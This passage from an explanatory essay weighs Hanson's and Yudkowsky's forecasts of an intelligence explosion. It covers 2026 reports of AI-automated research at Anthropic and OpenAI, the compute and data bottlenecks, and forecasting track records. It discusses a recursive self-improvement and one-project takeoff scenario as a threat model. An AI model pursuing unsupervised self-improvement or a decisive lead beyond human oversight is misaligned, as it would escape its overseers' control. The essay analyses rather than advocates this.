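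A short lead could also matter more if progress sped up. At 14 points a year, a three-month lead puts the leader 3.5 points ahead on the index. At ten times that rate, it would put the leader 35 points ahead, more than the difference between o1 and Astra. Yudkowsky's forecast could therefore come true without leads getting longer, provided that progress speeds up enough before followers can copy the leader's work.

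### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Whether progress will speed up that much depends on what happens when AI does more of the research. Epoch AI describes the usual model of this, which resembles Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, with the returns to AI software research in place of *k*. Published estimates of those returns range from below 1 to above 1 and are very uncertain.

The leading laboratories reported much more automation in 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its software in May. In September it said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also published in September, that it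 had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still chose what to work on.

An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Writing the code for an experiment is evidently easier for these systems than reaching a conclusion that specialists will accept.

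Even large gains in automation can have a fairly small effect at first. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If the Capabilities Index sped up by the same amount, it would rise by 19 points a year instead of 14. After six months it would be about 2.5 points higher than on the old trend, not much more than GPT-5's distance from the trend. The steady index therefore shows that no explosion had begun by September, but a moderate acceleration could have started without being visible yet.

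Better algorithms may also be of little use until there is more hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough computing power for training to make use of them. If automated researchers found methods that could use 100 times as much computing power as their laboratory had, they would gain little from them until somebody built the data centres. The delay would give rivals time to learn about the methods, but it would also favour whichever company had the most chips.

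Data could be another limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without preventing it. It responds to the objection that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which might take years or decades to collect. Patel and Han report a related point from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that much past progress in training text came from trying different filters and testing the results, which automated researchers could do themselves. If so, the piecemeal work that Hanson expects to slow progress could be some of the easiest to speed up.

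### How the forecasts have done

Hanson's best-known forecast, of when human-level AI will arrive, is his least successful so far. In 2019 he thought it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this estimate on asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level, and at that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

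Hanson asked the question this way because he thinks people are overconfident about distant, abstract events and more realistic about problems they have worked on for years. When researchers are asked directly in surveys, many say that human-level AI is 40 or 50 years away. When the question is when most people will lose their jobs to machines, the answers are about twice as long, though the two events should come close together.

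The period that Hanson's estimate covers is far from over, but we can compare the estimate with progress so far. At 10 per cent every 20 years, AI should have moved only about 3.5 percentage points closer to human level between 2019 and 2026. That is hard to believe, because in those years programs went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing most of the code at a leading laboratory. Hanson's method also requires stable conditions, which didn't hold because the computing power used for leading models had already begun to grow enormously.

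Hanson replied that people were just as impressed in earlier booms. He counted booms of interest in AI or automation in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each with demonstrations of machines doing things they had never done before. He accepted that AlphaGo was a large step, but thought it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing. His case is stronger by his preferred measure, the number of workers that machines have replaced.

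Yudkowsky made the better forecast on one question. In early 2022 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, estimated the chance that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent and Christiano put it below 8. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had. This is a modest point in his favour on the speed of progress, but it doesn't show whether one project will get far ahead.

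Yudkowsky's larger forecast, that one project would probably jump far ahead of the world, hasn't come true. Two of the conditions he listed for it, few leading projects and a lot of secrecy, now hold at least in part. The other two don't, because nearly all the leading systems use similar designs, so improvements can spread, and no developer is known to have a basic algorithm that the others lack. He never gave a firm date for the jump, but in a 2017 bet he took $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan and agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

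Both men can answer that the real test is still to come. The jump Yudkowsky predicts would begin only when an AI becomes good enough at improving itself, and Hanson regards narrow programs such as AlphaGo Zero as weak evidence about general AI. In a podcast with Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said he had asked Hanson "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending". Hanson offered the citation test in answer. Yudkowsky's own forecast is also hard to test in advance, because he could expect laboratories to stay closely matched for years until one of them pulls away.
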